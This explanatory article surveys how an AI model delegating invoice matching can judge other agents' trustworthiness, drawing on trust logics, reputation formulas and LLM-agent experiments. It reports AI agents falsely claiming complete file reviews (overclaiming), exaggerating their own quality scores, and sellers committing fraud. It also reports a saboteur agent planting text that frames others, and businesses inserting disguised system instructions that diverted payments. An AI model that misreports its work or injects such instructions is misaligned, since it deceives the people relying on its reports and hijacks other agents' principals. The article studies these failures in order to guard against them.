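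1. Bel(A, Told(A, B, m)). The assistant has read B's report.
2. Trust(A, B, m). It trusts B's judgement on m.
3. Bel(A, m). This follows from steps 1 and 2 by acceptance.
4. Bel(A, m → g). The assistant believes that if the invoices match, the ledger balances.
5. Bel(A, g). This follows from steps 3 and 4 by the first axiom of belief.
6. Bel(A, Trust(A, B, m)). This follows from step 2 by awareness.

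By step 6 the assistant can tell the owner that its belief in a balanced ledger depends on B's report. It cannot derive m or g themselves, since B may be wrong. It also cannot derive that B believes the report unless it also adopts cautious trust, which requires it to believe that B is both sincere and competent.

Suppose the assistant then finds ten invoices with no payment and stops believing m. It still believes that B reported m, so by acceptance it must stop trusting B about m. Under cautious trust, it must also give up its belief in B's sincerity or competence. The axioms do not determine which, so the assistant has to find out with tests like those for inability and unwillingness.

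The symmetric axiom is reasonable when the assistant asks an open question and would accept either answer. It is a poor choice if B earns a fee for every match. The assistant might then believe B when B says that an invoice has no matching payment, but doubt B when B claims to have found a payment.

Two sources can also disagree. If B reports m and the bank's agent reports ¬m, an assistant that trusted both would believe a contradiction, so it must withdraw trust from at least one. Leturc and Bonnet define a weaker attitude, *trust in sincerity*, which implies only that the assistant believes that B believes m. The assistant can trust the sincerity of both sources, because honest agents can disagree, but it cannot trust the sincerity of a single source that asserts both m and ¬m.

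In Liau's logic, trust in one statement does not automatically extend to another. The assistant may trust B's statement that all 2,000 invoices match because the total has to agree with the bank balance, but that check does not help it judge a statement about a single invoice.

Dastani and colleagues object that the logic explains the consequences of trust but not where trust comes from. They add *topics* and questions to it. In their example, an agent needs to know an interest rate, and it first asks three web services for an exchange rate it already knows. If a service answers correctly, the agent trusts it on the whole topic of financial information, including interest rates. B could test C in the same way with yesterday's dollar rate. Dastani and colleagues assume that a service has nothing to gain from appearing trustworthy when it isn't. Without that assumption, a dishonest C could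 answer the easy question correctly and then cheat on the yen.

### Trust as dependence

A firm that hires B on a market usually cannot inspect B's beliefs or intentions. Singh (2011), in *Trust as Dependence*, argues that designers of such systems should not have to define trust in those terms. Here Dep(A, B, r, u) denotes his kind of trust, in which A depends on B to bring about u if r becomes true. A *commitment*, Com(B, A, r, u), is B's undertaking to A to bring about u if r becomes true. Singh treats trust and commitment as separate and proposes postulates that can link them.

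Suppose the assistant depends on B to match the invoices once the assistant has sent the files and the owner has approved the fee. After the assistant sends the files, the only remaining condition is the owner's approval. When the owner approves the fee, the dependence becomes unconditional, and B would betray the assistant's trust by failing to match the invoices. Once B has matched them, the dependence ends, and on Singh's account the assistant no longer trusts B for this job because it has nothing left to expect.

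Three of his postulates are useful for checking a design:

| Postulate | Formula |
|---|---|
| The assistant relies on whatever B has committed to | Com(B, A, r, u) → Dep(A, B, r, u) |
| B has committed to whatever the assistant relies on it for | Dep(A, B, r, u) → Com(B, A, r, u) |
| What the assistant unconditionally relies on B for does happen | Dep(A, B, ⊤, u) → Real(u) |

Real(u) means that u comes true in the actual course of events. If the assistant relies on B to flag doubtful matches but B never committed to doing so, the second postulate fails. The firm has then found a gap in its contract, and B has broken no promise. The third postulate describes trust that turns out to be well placed, and a system can satisfy it by luck.

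Singh applies the approach to a motor-insurance claim that involves a driver, a call centre, an insurer, a firm of consultants and a garage. The driver may not know the garage, but he has more reason to trust it if the insurer has committed to correcting a bad repair. The approach suits hired agents because messages and contracts record their commitments, so nobody has to guess what B intends. It does not show whether B will keep its commitments. Singh compares his postulates to the rules of probability, which constrain what someone may consistently believe without supplying the beliefs.

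### Why trust does not pass down the chain

If the assistant trusts B and B trusts C, it doesn't necessarily follow that the assistant trusts C. Logicians refute an inference like this by building a *countermodel*, a situation where all the axioms and both premises are true but the conclusion is false.

Let x be "the converted yen total is right". There are two worlds, one in which x is true and one in which x is false. In both of them, C has told the assistant and B that x is true, while B has told the assistant nothing. The agents' attitudes are the same in both worlds:

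| | Worlds it considers possible | Believes x? | Whose judgement it trusts on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | both | no | B's |
| B | only the one in which x is true | yes | C's |

Trust(A, B, x) and Trust(B, C, x) are therefore true, and Trust(A, C, x) is false. The model also satisfies Liau's two basic axioms, acceptance and awareness. B heard x from C, trusts C about x and believes x, as acceptance requires. The assistant trusts B about x but has not heard x from B, so acceptance does not require it to believe x. It heard x from C and does not believe it, so under the axioms it cannot trust C about x. Awareness holds because the trust relations are the same in both worlds.

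For the same reason, the assistant believes that B trusts C, but this belief does not make it trust C. It trusts B's judgement about the yen total, but not about who else is reliable.

The transferability axiom would close the gap, but in the form that Dastani and colleagues print it is far too strong. It does not require the assistant to trust B at all. An assistant that learned of a known fraudster's trust in C would have to trust C too. A safer rule needs two premises:

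Bel(A, Trust(B, C, x)) ∧ Trust(A, B, Trust(B, C, x)) → Trust(A, C, x).

The assistant must believe that B trusts C, and it must trust B's judgement of C. Trusting B about the yen total is neither required nor enough. If the assistant does trust that judgement, B's own report is enough to convince it that B trusts C. The rule is still a substantive assumption, which a firm might accept if B judges C by standards as strict as the firm's own and C will treat the firm's work as carefully as it treats B's. Numerical models usually discount B's recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it outright.

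Trust in sincerity does not pass down the chain either. Leturc and Bonnet show that if the assistant trusts B's sincerity when B says it trusts C's sincerity about x, the assistant can conclude that B believes that C believes x. B may be sincere but still wrong about C.

C's mistakes can still reach the assistant. If C tells B that x is true, B believes it. If B then repeats it to the assistant, the assistant believes it too, because it trusts B about x. Each step uses only the acceptance axiom. C's wrong exchange rates can therefore end up in the accounts even if the assistant refuses to trust C or has never heard of it.

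Singh handles the chain by treating B and C as a team. Suppose the assistant depends on B for correct euro amounts, and B depends on C for conversions that would guarantee them. If sending B the files also gives C what it needs, the assistant may depend on the team ⟨B, C⟩ for the conversions. Singh's postulates do not let it infer that it may depend on C alone. Another postulate allows anyone who trusts B to trust any team that includes B, which is riskier for sub-delegation. Singh says this suits only cooperative teams whose members' conflicts have been resolved, and a careless C would make the team worse than B working alone.

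### Gains and costs

The main benefit of stating trust in logic is that it makes assumptions visible. Pezlar (2026), in *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge*, gives a logic of trust in programs. Anything that someone has verified counts as trusted, but trust does not guarantee success, since a program can pass its tests and fail later. In this logic, a false statement implies a contradiction, and trust carries over to whatever a trusted statement implies, so anyone who trusts a false statement also trusts a contradiction. Adding a rule that nobody trusts a contradiction would therefore make misplaced trust impossible. Pezlar calls this a strong result and leaves the rule optional.

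Programs can do this checking. Dastani and colleagues translate Liau's trust operator into standard modal operators, partly so that existing theorem provers can handle it. A firm could write down whom the assistant trusts, add a policy that no unapproved agent's figures may enter the accounts, and use a prover to check whether the two are compatible. They are incompatible in the chain just described, so the firm could require B to name the source of every figure.

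The drawback of these logics is that an agent unrealistically believes everything that follows from its beliefs, however long the proof. Many of the matches follow from the invoices and the bank file by arithmetic and comparison, so an ideal assistant that had read both would already believe them and would hardly need B.

If trust has no degrees, an assistant that trusts a large batch of reports can be forced to believe something that is probably false. Suppose B gets each match right with probability 0.999 and its errors are independent. An assistant that trusts B on every invoice believes each of the 2,000 reports, and must therefore believe that all 2,000 are correct, although the probability of that is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5 per cent. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) avoids all-or-nothing trust with a probabilistic logic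 of beliefs, goals and intentions, designed for automated verification, though someone still has to supply the probabilities. The logic can express, for instance, that one agent will eventually trust another with at least a given probability.

Herzig and colleagues' definition also requires the trustor to attribute intentions to the trustee, which is risky with a language model whose operator can change its instructions without the trustor seeing. Liau's and Singh's logics don't require this, but they give the assistant less to investigate when something goes wrong. Singh's approach seems the most practical for a firm deciding what to put in B's contract, while Herzig and colleagues' definition is better for diagnosing a failure.

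### Use with language-model agents

No published work since 2025 appears to run language-model agents on the logics of Herzig, Liau or Singh. Some researchers have used the concepts without the logic. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, including the logician Lorini, argue that symbolic reasoning often fails in changing, uncontrolled settings. They put Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory into a prompt and asked four models to assess the trust between a professor and a prospective doctoral student. After the student missed a second deadline, GPT-4o judged that the professor's trust in the student's competence had become fragile. It also attributed a request to the professor that he had never made. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in language-model agents, also describes agents in terms of belief and intent, but gives each belief a trust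 score between 0 and 1.

*Modal Logic Neural Networks* (Sulc and Naddour, 2025) applies a logic of belief to a negotiation among six copies of a language model, one of which was a saboteur. The agents negotiated a $50,000 budget over twelve rounds. A separate, fixed model scored how strongly each remark supported or contradicted the statement that the budget was fair. The system then learned a six-by-six table of how much each agent should trust each of the others, and lowered trust in agents whose positions were inconsistent. For comparison, the researchers asked the same language model to read the transcript and name the saboteur.

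The logical system and the language model both caught an obvious saboteur in all 15 runs. When the saboteur changed position politely while an honest agent was loud, the logical system caught it in 12 runs and the language model in 3. When the saboteur planted text that framed an honest agent, the logical system caught it in 15 runs and the language model in 5. The scoring model without the modal logic caught the saboteur in 15, 13 and 15 runs respectively, so the logic did not improve detection. But it gave an analyst a table showing which agent had lost trust and which remarks were responsible, and it kept text planted by one agent from lowering trust in another.

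## Judging an agent with no track record

Suppose the assistant has never worked with B and has no contact with anyone who has. It can still read B's description of itself, test B, look for an *attestation* (a signed statement by another party about B's identity, ability or work), or infer something from the class of agents B belongs to. A dishonest operator can fake all four kinds of evidence, but some are much harder to fake than others.

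| Evidence | What it bears on | What a fake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Mostly competence | Writing a sentence |
| Test or trial task | Competence, and willingness if B cannot tell that it is a test | Doing good work until the trial ends |
| Attestation | Competence if the issuer ran tests, willingness if it audited past conduct | Deceiving, bribing or impersonating the issuer |
| Class membership | Both, as far as similar agents behave alike | Copying the visible features of the class |

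### Descriptions and tests

Agents on an open network can find one another through machine-readable profiles. In Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, this profile is called an Agent Card. *LDP* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol, lists seven fields on the card: name, description, version, web address, skills, authentication methods and supported protocols. The assistant could learn from B's card that B matches invoices, but not how often it matches them correctly. The profile proposed in *LDP* has more than twenty fields, including the underlying model, the data-handling policy and a quality score between 0 and 1 for each skill. If B's operator fills in the score, though, it is still an unverified claim, only more precise.

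Exaggeration attracts clients as long as they choose by description. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulates a marketplace in which language-model merchants write their own listings. Each merchant sees only some of its product's true attributes, and buyers prefer listings with more desirable attributes, so a merchant can attract buyers in the short term by making up the attributes it can't see. Even an honest operator may publish too high a figure if it relies on the agent's overconfident estimate.

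A test is harder to fake because B has to produce correct work. Suppose the assistant sends B 50 old invoices whose correct matches it already knows, and accepts B if it makes at most one error. An agent that gets 99 per cent of invoices right will pass about 91 per cent of the time, while one that gets 90 per cent right will pass about 3 per cent. Luck is therefore a minor problem. A bigger one is that B's operator could use an expensive model during the trial and a cheap one afterwards. The assistant can guard against this by mixing known invoices into the real work, which also tests B's willingness if B cannot pick them out.

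### Stereotypes as starting values

An assistant that has never dealt with B may have dealt with many similar agents. *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013) proposes that a trustor learn which visible features go with reliable behaviour in the partners it knows, then use these associations, called stereotypes, to judge strangers.

Taylor, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping Trust with Partial and Subjective Observability*, set out a version of the method. The trustor first works out its trust in each agent it has dealt with, using only its own experience. It then trains a decision tree to predict that trust from the agents' visible features. When a stranger appears, the trustor feeds the stranger's features into the tree and takes the output, *a*, as its starting value in the formula

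trust = (p + 2a) / (p + n + 2),

where p and n are the numbers of good and bad dealings with that particular agent. With no dealings, trust equals *a*. A trustor without stereotypes sets *a* to 0.5, treating success and failure as equally likely.

Suppose the assistant has learned from experience to start agents at 0.7 if their operators publish error logs and at 0.4 if they don't. B's operator publishes a log, so B starts at 0.7. The starting value counts only as much as two jobs, so B's own record soon outweighs it. After eight good jobs and two bad ones, B's score would be 0.78 with the log and 0.73 without it.

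Taylor and colleagues tested the method in a simulated market with 100 trustees and 20 trustors over 250 rounds. In each round, every trustor chose among ten random trustees and could consult ten other trustors. Each agent had a 5 per cent chance of being replaced after each round, so it stayed for about 20 rounds on average and never dealt with most of the market. Trustors that used stereotypes gained more than those that relied only on their own experience and others' reports.

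The simulation also tested what happens when trustors perceive features differently, as two passengers might disagree about whether a taxi's boot has suitable space for suitcases. If a trustor described a stranger's features to others without naming the stranger, the others' stereotypes became much less useful. Taylor and colleagues largely solved this by having the trustor use agents that both parties had seen to learn how the other party would have described the same features.

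Simulated trustees have fixed traits, but real operators can change theirs. Once clients prefer agents with error logs, careless operators will publish them too, and having a log will no longer predict whether an agent is reliable. A trait remains informative only if it is more burdensome for bad agents than for good ones. For example, an operator could offer to refund the cost of every error. If the client can enforce the refund, the offer is ruinous for an operator whose agent is inaccurate but costs little if the agent is accurate.

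For an AI agent, the most obvious feature is the model behind it or the company that made it. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 language models from eight providers thousands of choices between hotels to estimate what each model valued. For one more point on a ten-point review score, GPT-5.4 would pay an estimated $107 a night, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini $222, and the even smaller GPT-5.4 Nano $500. Models from the same provider were no more alike in their hotel brand preferences than models from different providers. More capable models chose more consistently, so a model's general ability may still be a useful feature. But the assistant should not assume that B shares the tendencies of a related model it has used before.

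Stereotypes can also be unfair to newcomers. If the assistant only delegates to agents it trusts above 0.8, and it gives agents without an error log 0.4, it will never hire them. They then have no chance to prove it wrong, and its records will never include the good agents it turned away. *Cooperation and trust in the presence of bias* (Şensoy, 2014) formalises this kind of bias and analyses its effect on cooperation using the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. Burnett and colleagues show that stereotypes can also help an agent detect unwanted bias in the opinions it receives from others.

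### The provenance paradox

Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, examined what happens when a program hands each task to the agent that reports the highest quality. He simulated ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three added between 0.35 and 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. The quality of each piece of work was the agent's true quality plus a little random noise. Prakash ran 100 tasks under each of three rules:

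| How the program chose an agent | Average quality of the work | Share of tasks going to exaggerators |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 25% |
| By self-claimed quality | 0.55 | 100% |
| By attested quality | 0.95 | 0% |

Choosing agents by the quality they claimed was worse than choosing at random, which Prakash calls the *provenance paradox*. It arises when weak agents exaggerate so much more than strong ones that the agent with the highest claim is worse than average. If every agent instead added 0.05 to its score, the ranking would stay the same and the program would still pick the best agent.

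Prakash built this condition into his main experiment, so the result illustrates the danger but does not show how common it is. He also varied the proportion of dishonest agents, the size of their exaggerations and the number of agents. Choosing by self-claimed scores did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 combinations, mostly where at least 30 per cent of the agents were dishonest and their exaggerations were medium or large. When fewer agents lied or they exaggerated less, self-claimed scores could still be better than random choice.

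The simulation set each agent's attested quality equal to its true quality, so the result for attestation is an upper bound. Prakash lists the lack of a concrete system for issuing attestations as a limitation.

He also ran ten reasoning tasks on real models: Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku instructed to answer in one or two sentences. The restricted copy claimed the highest quality, so self-claimed routing gave it every task. Its answers averaged 8.90 out of 10, against 9.30 for random choice. Attested routing, which always chose Sonnet, also scored 9.30, no better than random choice. This evidence is weak, because there were only ten tasks and Sonnet graded the answers, including its own.

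Prakash's proposed protocol labels each quality score by its origin: the agent itself, the system's own record of the agent's recent work, a trusted issuer, or an outside benchmark. A program can then ignore scores that agents give themselves. He warns that a score applies only to the skill tested and becomes outdated when the operator updates the model. *DecisionBench* (2026), a benchmark for delegation between models, suggests what a useful attestation could contain. In one version, the benchmark gives each model its peers' measured pass rates on their three strongest and two weakest skills. An attestation with this information would cover B's weak skills, which its operator would be unlikely to advertise.

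### How language-model agents choose strangers

Even good evidence is of little use to an assistant that misreads it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that researchers at Microsoft built to study how language-model agents choose suppliers. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents represent restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want two particular dishes and outdoor seating. The assistant searches a directory, messages businesses, receives offers and pays for one, with instructions to meet every requirement at the lowest price. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

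When the directory returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But all the models favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and in most cases they almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the smallest advantage, when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, was about 4.5-fold. If B and a better agent both bid for the invoices, B could win by replying faster.

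When the directory returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrive early and get accepted.

Order can also matter when an agent sees all its options at once. In Bansal and colleagues' tests with three identical businesses, the stronger models chose each position in the search results about equally often, but Qwen3-4B, a small model, picked the third in 57 to 67 per cent of cases. Kireyev requires a model to pass a test of attention to the options before attributing preferences to it. Of the 28 models he tested, 23 passed. The other five, all fairly small, chose the first hotel in 88 to 100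 per cent of cases, whatever its price or quality.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) found order effects in newer models too. When two tools had identical listings, GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 Mini each chose the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second more often. Nano's preference for the first disappeared when one tool plainly did not cover the country or language in the request, which suggests that order mattered most when the listings gave the model few other reasons to choose between the tools.

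Wang mainly tested whether praise changes an agent's choice. In experiments with a design fixed in advance, he added phrases such as "world-class" to one of two tool descriptions. With four kinds of praise together, the share of trials in which the model chose that tool rose by 44 percentage points for Nano and 43 for Mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, had about the same effect as a single superlative.

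Praise also led the models to choose tools that could not do the job, but only when a numerical limit made the tool unsuitable. It raised the share of trials in which Nano chose a tool with too low a limit from 16 to 51 per cent, and Mini's share from 0 to 21 per cent. In the worst case, Nano chose a praised tool with a 5-megabyte limit for a 300-megabyte file in 80 per cent of trials. An assistant with 2,000 invoices could similarly hire an agent described as "industry-leading" that accepts only 500 at a time.

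Bansal and colleagues tested outright deception by having businesses' descriptions include false credentials, invented customer reviews, scare stories about competitors or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though disguised instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, such instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. False credentials and invented reviews also misled the small models.

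Wang's results are less reassuring about stronger models. In a separate, exploratory study, all five he tested preferred sales language to a neutral description, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the weakest preference. The difference may come from the task. Bansal and colleagues' assistants had specific requirements and could question the businesses, whereas Wang's models had to choose immediately, often between two adequate tools.

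None of these experiments tests whether an agent can judge a stranger's willingness. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) comes closer by simulating markets for services, such as car repairs, in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. In such markets, a price list can show whether a seller has a reason to cheat. Suppose B earns 10 cents on a routine match and €1.50 on a disputed one. B then has a reason to put routine invoices through the dispute procedure, which it would not have if it earned the same on both. The buyers in the experiment, which ran on GPT-5.1, looked mostly at the price and did not draw such inferences, and the sellers got away with widespread fraud.

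The firm can prevent some of these errors by changing what the assistant sees. It can collect offers until a deadline and compare them together, so that replying first gives no advantage. It can also shuffle the offers, remove the sales text and put each agent's limits in separate fields. In Wang's experiments, using fields without sales text raised Nano's correct choices on numeric limits from 49 to 88 per cent. Warning the models that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one model in five.

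### Trial, attestation or low trust

For invoice matching, a small trial is the best choice because the assistant has old invoices with known answers and can undo a wrong match. Tomašev and colleagues use these two properties, verifiability and reversibility, to judge how much trust a task requires. A trial still takes time and incurs fees, so its value depends on how much is at stake.

An attestation is more useful when the assistant could not judge B's answers itself. If the firm needs advice on Japanese sales tax, the assistant may be unable to tell a good answer from a fluent wrong one, but a professional body could. The assistant should check that the attestation covers this skill and the current version of the model, and that the issuer does not depend on B's operator for its income.

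If the job is too small to justify a trial and no attestation exists, the assistant can start from low trust and limit the damage B could do. In *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2011) show in simulation that controls such as explicit incentives and monitoring can support delegation when trust is low. Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping the value of low-trust agents' transactions and making oversight mandatory. For example, the assistant could give B 100 invoices and a copy of the ledger, but no power to pay anyone.

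A stereotype can then determine the length of B's trial instead of whether B gets one. Suppose the assistant again needs trust above 0.8, and counts each correct trial batch as one good dealing. Under the formula above, an agent that starts at 0.7 needs two good batches, while one that starts at 0.4 needs five but can still win the contract. Waiving the trial for newcomers would reward *whitewashing*, in which an operator drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one.

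## Updating trust from one's own dealings

Once B has done some work for the firm, the assistant can judge B by the results. The simplest way is to count the jobs that went well and those that went badly. Researchers often turn these counts into an estimate with the *beta model*. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed it for online marketplaces that collect ratings from many users, but the same arithmetic works for one assistant's private record.

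### Counting successes and failures

The beta model assumes that every job B does has the same unknown probability p of succeeding. Before the first job, the assistant treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Each success multiplies the plausibility of a value of p by p itself, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − p. After r successes and s failures, the plausibility of p is therefore proportional to

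pʳ × (1 − p)ˢ.

Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution. Its average gives the probability that the next job will succeed:

estimate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The estimate for B is 0.5 with no jobs on record and 0.67 after one success, so a single good job does not raise it to 1. The formula that Taylor and colleagues used for strangers reduces to this one when the starting value is 0.5.

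If B has done eight jobs well and two badly, the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. If it has done 80 well and 20 badly, the estimate is 81/102, or 0.79. The two estimates are close, but the second is much more certain. There is a 95 per cent chance that B's true reliability is between 0.48 and 0.94 on the shorter record, and between 0.71 and 0.87 on the longer one. The chance that it is below 0.60 is 12 per cent on the shorter record and practically zero on the longer one.

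For a single job, a risk-neutral assistant needs only the estimate, which it can use as P in Coleman's rule. The more evidence there is behind the estimate, the less the next result will move it. One more failure would lower it from 0.75 to 0.69 on the short record, but only from 0.794 to 0.786 on the long one.

Jobs can also succeed in part, so Jøsang and Ismail allow r and s to be fractions. A half-satisfactory job can add 0.5 to each. They also suggest giving valuable jobs more weight, so that many trivial ones don't count for too much. The assistant still has to decide whether 2,000 invoices are one job or 2,000. Counting every invoice separately makes the estimate look very certain, but the model assumes the results are independent. If B misreads one supplier's date format and gets 40 invoices wrong, that is closer to one failure than to 40.

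### Forgetting old dealings

The beta model treats p as fixed, so a job from two years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. Jøsang and Ismail correct for this with a *forgetting factor* λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the assistant multiplies the old values of r and s by λ. If λ is 1, all jobs count equally, and if λ is 0, only the last job counts.

*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of five successes followed by a failure. The failure lowers the estimate from 0.86 to 0.75 without forgetting, and from 0.75 to just under 0.5 with λ = 0.5. Forgetting also makes the order of results matter. With λ = 0.9, B's eight good jobs and two bad ones give an estimate of 0.79 if the bad ones came first and 0.66 if they came last.

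The drawback is that the assistant can never become very sure about any agent. With λ = 0.9, r and s together can never exceed the equivalent of ten jobs, so even an endless run of successes cannot raise the estimate above 11/12, or about 0.92. If mistakes are so costly that the firm requires 0.95, the assistant will never hire B, however well B works, unless λ is above 0.944.

ElSalamouny and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion to set λ to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of jobs over which the trustee's behaviour stays steady, but nobody had explained how to estimate m. They prefer to compare such shortcuts with a *hidden Markov model*, in which the trustee switches between states that the trustor cannot see. In one of their examples, the trustee usually succeeds in the first state, which it has a 1 per cent chance of leaving at each step, and fails 95 per cent of the time in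 the second. A trustor using this model would treat a run of failures as a sign that the trustee had switched states, but it would have to estimate many more quantities than r and s.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An estimate of 0.5 could mean that B fails half the time or that the assistant knows nothing about B. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, makes a similar contrast between the chance that a fair coin lands heads and the chance of life on some distant planet. He represents a trustor's view as an *opinion* made up of belief, disbelief, uncertainty and a *base rate*, which is the probability the trustor would assign without any evidence. The first three always add up to 1, and the assistant can calculate them from its record:

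| | Formula | No record | 8 good, 2 bad | 80 good, 20 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (b) | r / (r + s + 2) | 0 | 0.667 | 0.784 |
| Disbelief (d) | s / (r + s + 2) | 0 | 0.167 | 0.196 |
| Uncertainty (u) | 2 / (r + s + 2) | 1 | 0.167 | 0.020 |
| Base rate (a) | chosen separately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Expected value** | b + a × u | **0.5** | **0.75** | **0.794** |

The expected values equal the beta estimates. If a stereotype supplies a different base rate, they equal the results of Taylor and colleagues' formula.

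Opinions are useful when an expected value is too low for the job because they show whether the cause is uncertainty or disbelief. If it is uncertainty, the assistant can give B a small trial, but if it is disbelief, the assistant should look for another agent. Opinions also give agents a common form for combining their evidence. In *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, Jøsang calls an opinion with no uncertainty "dogmatic" and considers such opinions unnatural in practice, much as Marsh excluded blind trust from his scale.

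One weakness is that the uncertainty, u, depends only on the number of jobs. Ten successes and no failures give the same u (0.167) as five successes and five failures, although the beta curve for the perfect record is just over half as wide.

### What counts as a success

All these formulas require someone to decide whether a job succeeded. B's own report is the easiest evidence to get, but a recent experiment suggests that it is poor evidence.

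In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files. In one task the agents turned a software team's backlog into a plan, in another they vetted mathematical proofs, and in three they looked for problems in code. The researchers ran each of twelve models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the code reviews. Every collection was small enough for each model to take in at once. In the prompts, the researchers asked the agents to report what they had covered and did not pressure them to lie.

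Smyth and colleagues compared each final report with the log of what the agent had done. They were lenient, and counted a file as covered if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent. The 1,140 runs divided as follows:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

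When agents missed files, their reports were misleading 80 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Smyth and colleagues call a false claim of completion *overclaiming*, whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

Suppose the assistant hands out 100 such jobs and records a success unless the agent admits a gap. At these rates it would record 87 successes and 13 failures, and the beta model would estimate 0.86. If it counted only complete reviews as successes, it would record 32 successes and 68 failures, and the estimate would be 0.32. More reports of the same kind would make the assistant more certain of the first estimate, even though it is too high.

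Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32 per cent for agents that covered every file. But the study used only five tasks, which the researchers deliberately made demanding and developed mainly by testing Claude Opus. B could be more honest about a simpler job such as matching invoices.

In a further 1,200 runs, agents were either required to use subagents or prohibited from using them. Requiring subagents generally led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The assistant therefore has no reason to believe B more readily when B vouches for C's work.

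The assistant is safer counting only what it has checked. If it rechecks 100 of B's 2,000 matches at random and finds 95 correct, it should add 95 to r and 5 to s, which gives an estimate of 0.94 if B has no earlier record. The other 1,900 matches should add nothing to either count, because they may contain errors that nobody has looked for. Where rechecking is impractical, the assistant can at least compare B's report with a log of the files B opened, if B cannot edit the log.

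### When the agent behind a name changes

A record is also misleading if it describes an agent that no longer exists. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that DeepSeek kept the model name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while moving it through ten documented releases. They examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All offered versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that it was serving the same model it had evaluated.

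Providers do not announce every change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap test that repeatedly requests a single token and looks for shifts in the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. The researchers ran it hourly for more than four months on 189 model services from ten providers and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. They had no confirmed list of changes to check their results against, so some of the shifts they detected may have had other causes. B's operator can also change B's instructions or tools without changing the model.

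A forgetting factor adjusts too slowly to a sudden replacement. If the assistant learns that B has a new model, it can instead reset r and s to zero and use its old estimate as the base rate. If the old record was 80 good jobs and 20 bad ones, the new version starts at 0.79, but with complete uncertainty. Two failures would then lower the estimate to 0.40, compared with 0.78 if the assistant had kept the old counts. This method assumes that the new version probably resembles the old one. Clients can also look for services that identify versions reliably. Abraham and Bucknall note that the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a client can tell whether the deployment has changed.

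### How language-model agents respond to a record

The beta model prescribes how a trustor should update. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) examines what language models do by measuring how much they would pay to check a teammate's work.

In Chen's survival game, four agents are trapped in a room and need a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part of the password. For the other puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can do nothing, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all the survivors, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, so checking a teammate's answer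 lowers an agent's score, but relying on a wrong answer can get it killed.

Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth was a scripted teammate whose errors Chen controlled. The copies had to infer these errors from conflicting answers or from the death of a volunteer.

Some models check more than others by temperament, so Chen compared each one with a *memoryless* version of itself, which reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. If a model with memory checked less than its memoryless version after playing with a reliable teammate, Chen took the difference as a measure of trust. The results for six models were:

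| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, teammate always right | Checks per game, teammate wrong in game 1 only | Share of checks aimed at the teammate, no memory → wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
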